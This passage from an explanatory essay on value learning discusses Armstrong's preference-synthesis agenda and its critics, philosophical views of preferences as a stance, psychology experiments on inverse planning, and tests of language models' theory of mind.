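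An observer might instead look in the brain for the faculty people use to understand one another, and copy it. But that faculty may be as hard to separate from the rest of the brain as preferences are. Armstrong worries that an observer may have no principled way to identify it without already having it. This concerns the worst case, and only experiments could show how many labels a real system would need.

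### Armstrong's research agenda

In 2019 Armstrong proposed a way to build the assumptions in deliberately. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes a process in which the AI does most of the inferring, while people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method for combining what it infers.

The central concept is a partial preference, a comparison inside a person's own mental model between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Armstrong acknowledges that nothing in the universe compels us to count these comparisons as preferences, and that choosing to do so is the normative assumption. Under this definition, two people who behave identically in every situation could have different preferences if their mental models differ.

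The procedure has four main steps:

1. Find the partial preferences and how strongly the person holds each one. Since nobody has many in mind at any moment, the AI considers how the person would respond to short hypothetical questions, chosen so as not to push them towards new opinions.
2. Work out what the mental symbols refer to, by testing which facts in the world they predict.
3. Extend each partial preference to cases the person never considered, put them all on a common scale, and add them up.
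4. Let preferences about preferences, such as "I want to be more generous", raise or lower the weights of the others.

For someone on the sofa, "I'd rather rest than move" might have a weight of 3 and "I'd rather be fit than unfit" a weight of 2, so the method favours watching television over exercising. If the person also wishes to be less lazy, and this wish halves the weight of resting to 1.5, the method favours exercise. If the wish reduces the weight only by a fifth, to 2.4, it still favours television. The result depends on how strongly designers let such wishes change the other weights. Armstrong's rule is that a vague higher wish need not overrule a strong everyday one, and the person's own views about how to combine their preferences can adjust the method.

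Armstrong wants the result to be a utility function because other kinds of preference tend to be unstable in an agent that can modify itself. Armstrong aims for an adequate summary rather than an elegant one, and hopes that many ways of combining preferences would all avoid disaster. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences. Working through this example suggested that there might be a cleaner way to combine them.

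Critics have questioned the third step most. One reader wants conscious beings to have good experiences, but has no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one, and so doubts that machine learning could extend this preference to every possible world. Armstrong agreed that present methods can't, and assigned the problem to the second step. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects to utility functions more generally, because some values may be incommensurable, meaning no common scale can measure them. Armstrong expects the weighted sum to produce compromises between conflicting preferences, but preferences must already be on a common scale before they can be added.

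Another reader went further and concluded that if preferences exist only relative to a chosen way of modelling a person, the AI has no "actual preferences" to check its answer against. On this view, the best it can do is model people the way they would want to be modelled.

### A fact or a stance?

Armstrong similarly argues in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that "this agent has these preferences" is an interpretation we adopt for some purpose, not a fact about the world. He builds on Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Armstrong's purpose is instead to find preferences that someone could then satisfy, and predicting an agent well doesn't guarantee finding them.

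On this view, people find each other's preferences obvious because they interpret one another with the same inherited "empathy machine". To the ancient Norse, "Thor is angry" seemed a simpler explanation of thunder than any theory of electricity, because they already had the machinery for understanding anger. Armstrong says that an AI without that machinery could predict humans perfectly and conclude that they are fully rational, without being wrong.

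A commenter called Veedrac compared preferences to temperature. A temperature scale can give hotter things higher or lower numbers, and simplicity doesn't favour either choice, yet some things really are hotter than others. Similarly, the existence of many models of someone's preferences doesn't show that there is no fact about what they like. This is a good reply to anyone who argues otherwise from the theorem alone. But once we agree that boiling water counts as hot, every sensible scale puts other things in the same order, whereas planner-reward pairs that agree that one person likes coffee can still disagree about everything else.

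Kosoy, unlike Armstrong, has argued that values can be inferred from behaviour, because otherwise they would have to exist outside the physical universe.

One of her examples shows how behaviour might separate a mistake from a value. Someone is initially 90% sure that homeopathy works, and then sees a trial that favours conventional medicine. With no time to think, they take the homeopathic pill. With time, they realise that the trial is evidence of what works, and take the conventional one. An observer who knows what they would do in both cases can infer that they want to get well and have no particular attachment to homeopathy. The method helps less with the person on the sofa, who may think for an hour, conclude that they should exercise, and still keep watching.

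Kosoy's argument from physics proves less than she needs. Two people who behave identically in every situation could still have different brains, and that physical difference could make it true that they want different things. Physicalism therefore allows values to depend on the brain as well as on behaviour. It also does not settle which physical facts count, just as the heights of hills do not settle where people draw the line between a hill and a mountain.

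Philosophers worked on this problem before computer scientists did. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how to work out what he believes, wants and means. Lewis relied on constraints such as charity, roughly the assumption that Karl believes and wants what he should, given his history. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) takes a more recent version of the idea from Goldstein and Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. This rules out interpreting Alice as planning as badly as possible, because it assumes rationality from the start, but it leaves open how irrational a system can be while still being predicted well enough.

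### How people infer goals

Psychologists can study which assumptions people make when they infer goals from actions. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) describe this inference as an ill-posed problem that requires strong prior knowledge, and they test what that knowledge might be.

Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. A wall, sometimes with a gap in it, stood in the way. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The researchers then compared the average ratings with four models. Three, like Bayesian IRL, assumed that the dot usually takes efficient steps towards its goal. The fourth was a rule of thumb based only on the dot's latest move. In a second experiment, another 16 people watched 95 longer paths and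 judged what the goal had been at an earlier point.

| Model | Correlation with ratings during the path | Correlation with ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| A final goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The changing-goal model did best, but the rule of thumb came close, because in most mazes the latest move reveals the goal. But when the dot went around a wall with a gap in it and then made moves that suited A and B equally well, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B to be the goal, since a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. The rule of thumb gave A and B about equal ratings.

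People seem to infer goals by assuming that agents act roughly efficiently, at least when they watch dots move through mazes. Baker and colleagues cite studies in which infants under a year old already expected a moving shape to take the most efficient route to its goal, even after an obstacle was removed.

The participants in the experiment also had a lot of information beyond the dots' behaviour. Baker and colleagues told them that the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal, and marked the possible goals with letters. So the participants didn't have to consider whether an alien wanted to avoid A and planned badly. The correlations measure agreement between a model and people, so they don't show that people would be right about a real agent.

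Later studies have extended the approach. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), participants saw someone act on a set of blocks and judged which of two arrangements that person was aiming for, or saw the arrangement and judged the action. Their judgements correlated at 0.88 with those of a model of this kind. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) finds that a model has to represent the relationship between the people involved to explain how observers interpret everyday social behaviour, so the prior knowledge that observers use includes a good deal about social relationships.

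### Priors learned from human text

If a language model can learn all this knowledge from what people have written, nobody has to encode it by hand. The model's learned prior would then replace the universal one, favouring explanations that people would find natural over those with short programs.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combines a language model with Bayesian inverse planning. In one test, an observer called Carol watches what Alice chooses to eat. The language model, GPT-4o, generates hypotheses about Alice's preferences, lists six actions she could take at each step, and estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesis. The method then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hypothesis based on what Alice does. In controlled tests, this method inferred people's mental states better than asking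 the language model directly.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* that language models' inferences from other people's choices correlated highly with the inferences people draw. But the models predicted people's choices poorly because they assumed people were more rational than they are. People make the same mistake about each other, so a prior learned from human text may include it. An observer that used a prior with this error would tend to mistake biases for values.

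*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such inferences come from a consistent understanding of how beliefs and desires lead to action. In one task, a character chooses between a box of fruit nearby and a basket about 50 steps away. In the other, the choice is between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. The tasks have the same logic, with film genres in place of fruit and waiting in place of walking, so the answers in one should predict the answers in the other.

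| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two tasks |
|---|---|
| The character's beliefs | 0.78 |
| The character's action | 0.48 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 |
| The character's desires | 0.18 |

Desires, which matter most to a value learner, carried over worst. When GPT-4o inferred a mental state from an action, it often did not predict the same action from that state. Yet on each task alone, its predictions of actions agreed best with a model of human judgement that used beliefs, desires and costs. Agreement with people on familiar problems is therefore weak evidence of agreement on unfamiliar ones.

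Muchovej and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. Today's models are far more capable, so we can infer little from these numbers about how a current model would do. A better model might pass every such test. That would be good evidence that it had learned the assumptions people share, and a designer could then use those assumptions without having to state them. But because the tests use human judgement as the standard, passing them would not be evidence that the assumptions are correct.

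People do not always share the assumptions they use to interpret behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Training a model on the writing of both groups therefore provides no neutral answer about what someone wanted. The model's designers would have to choose which group's interpretation to follow, or how to combine the two.
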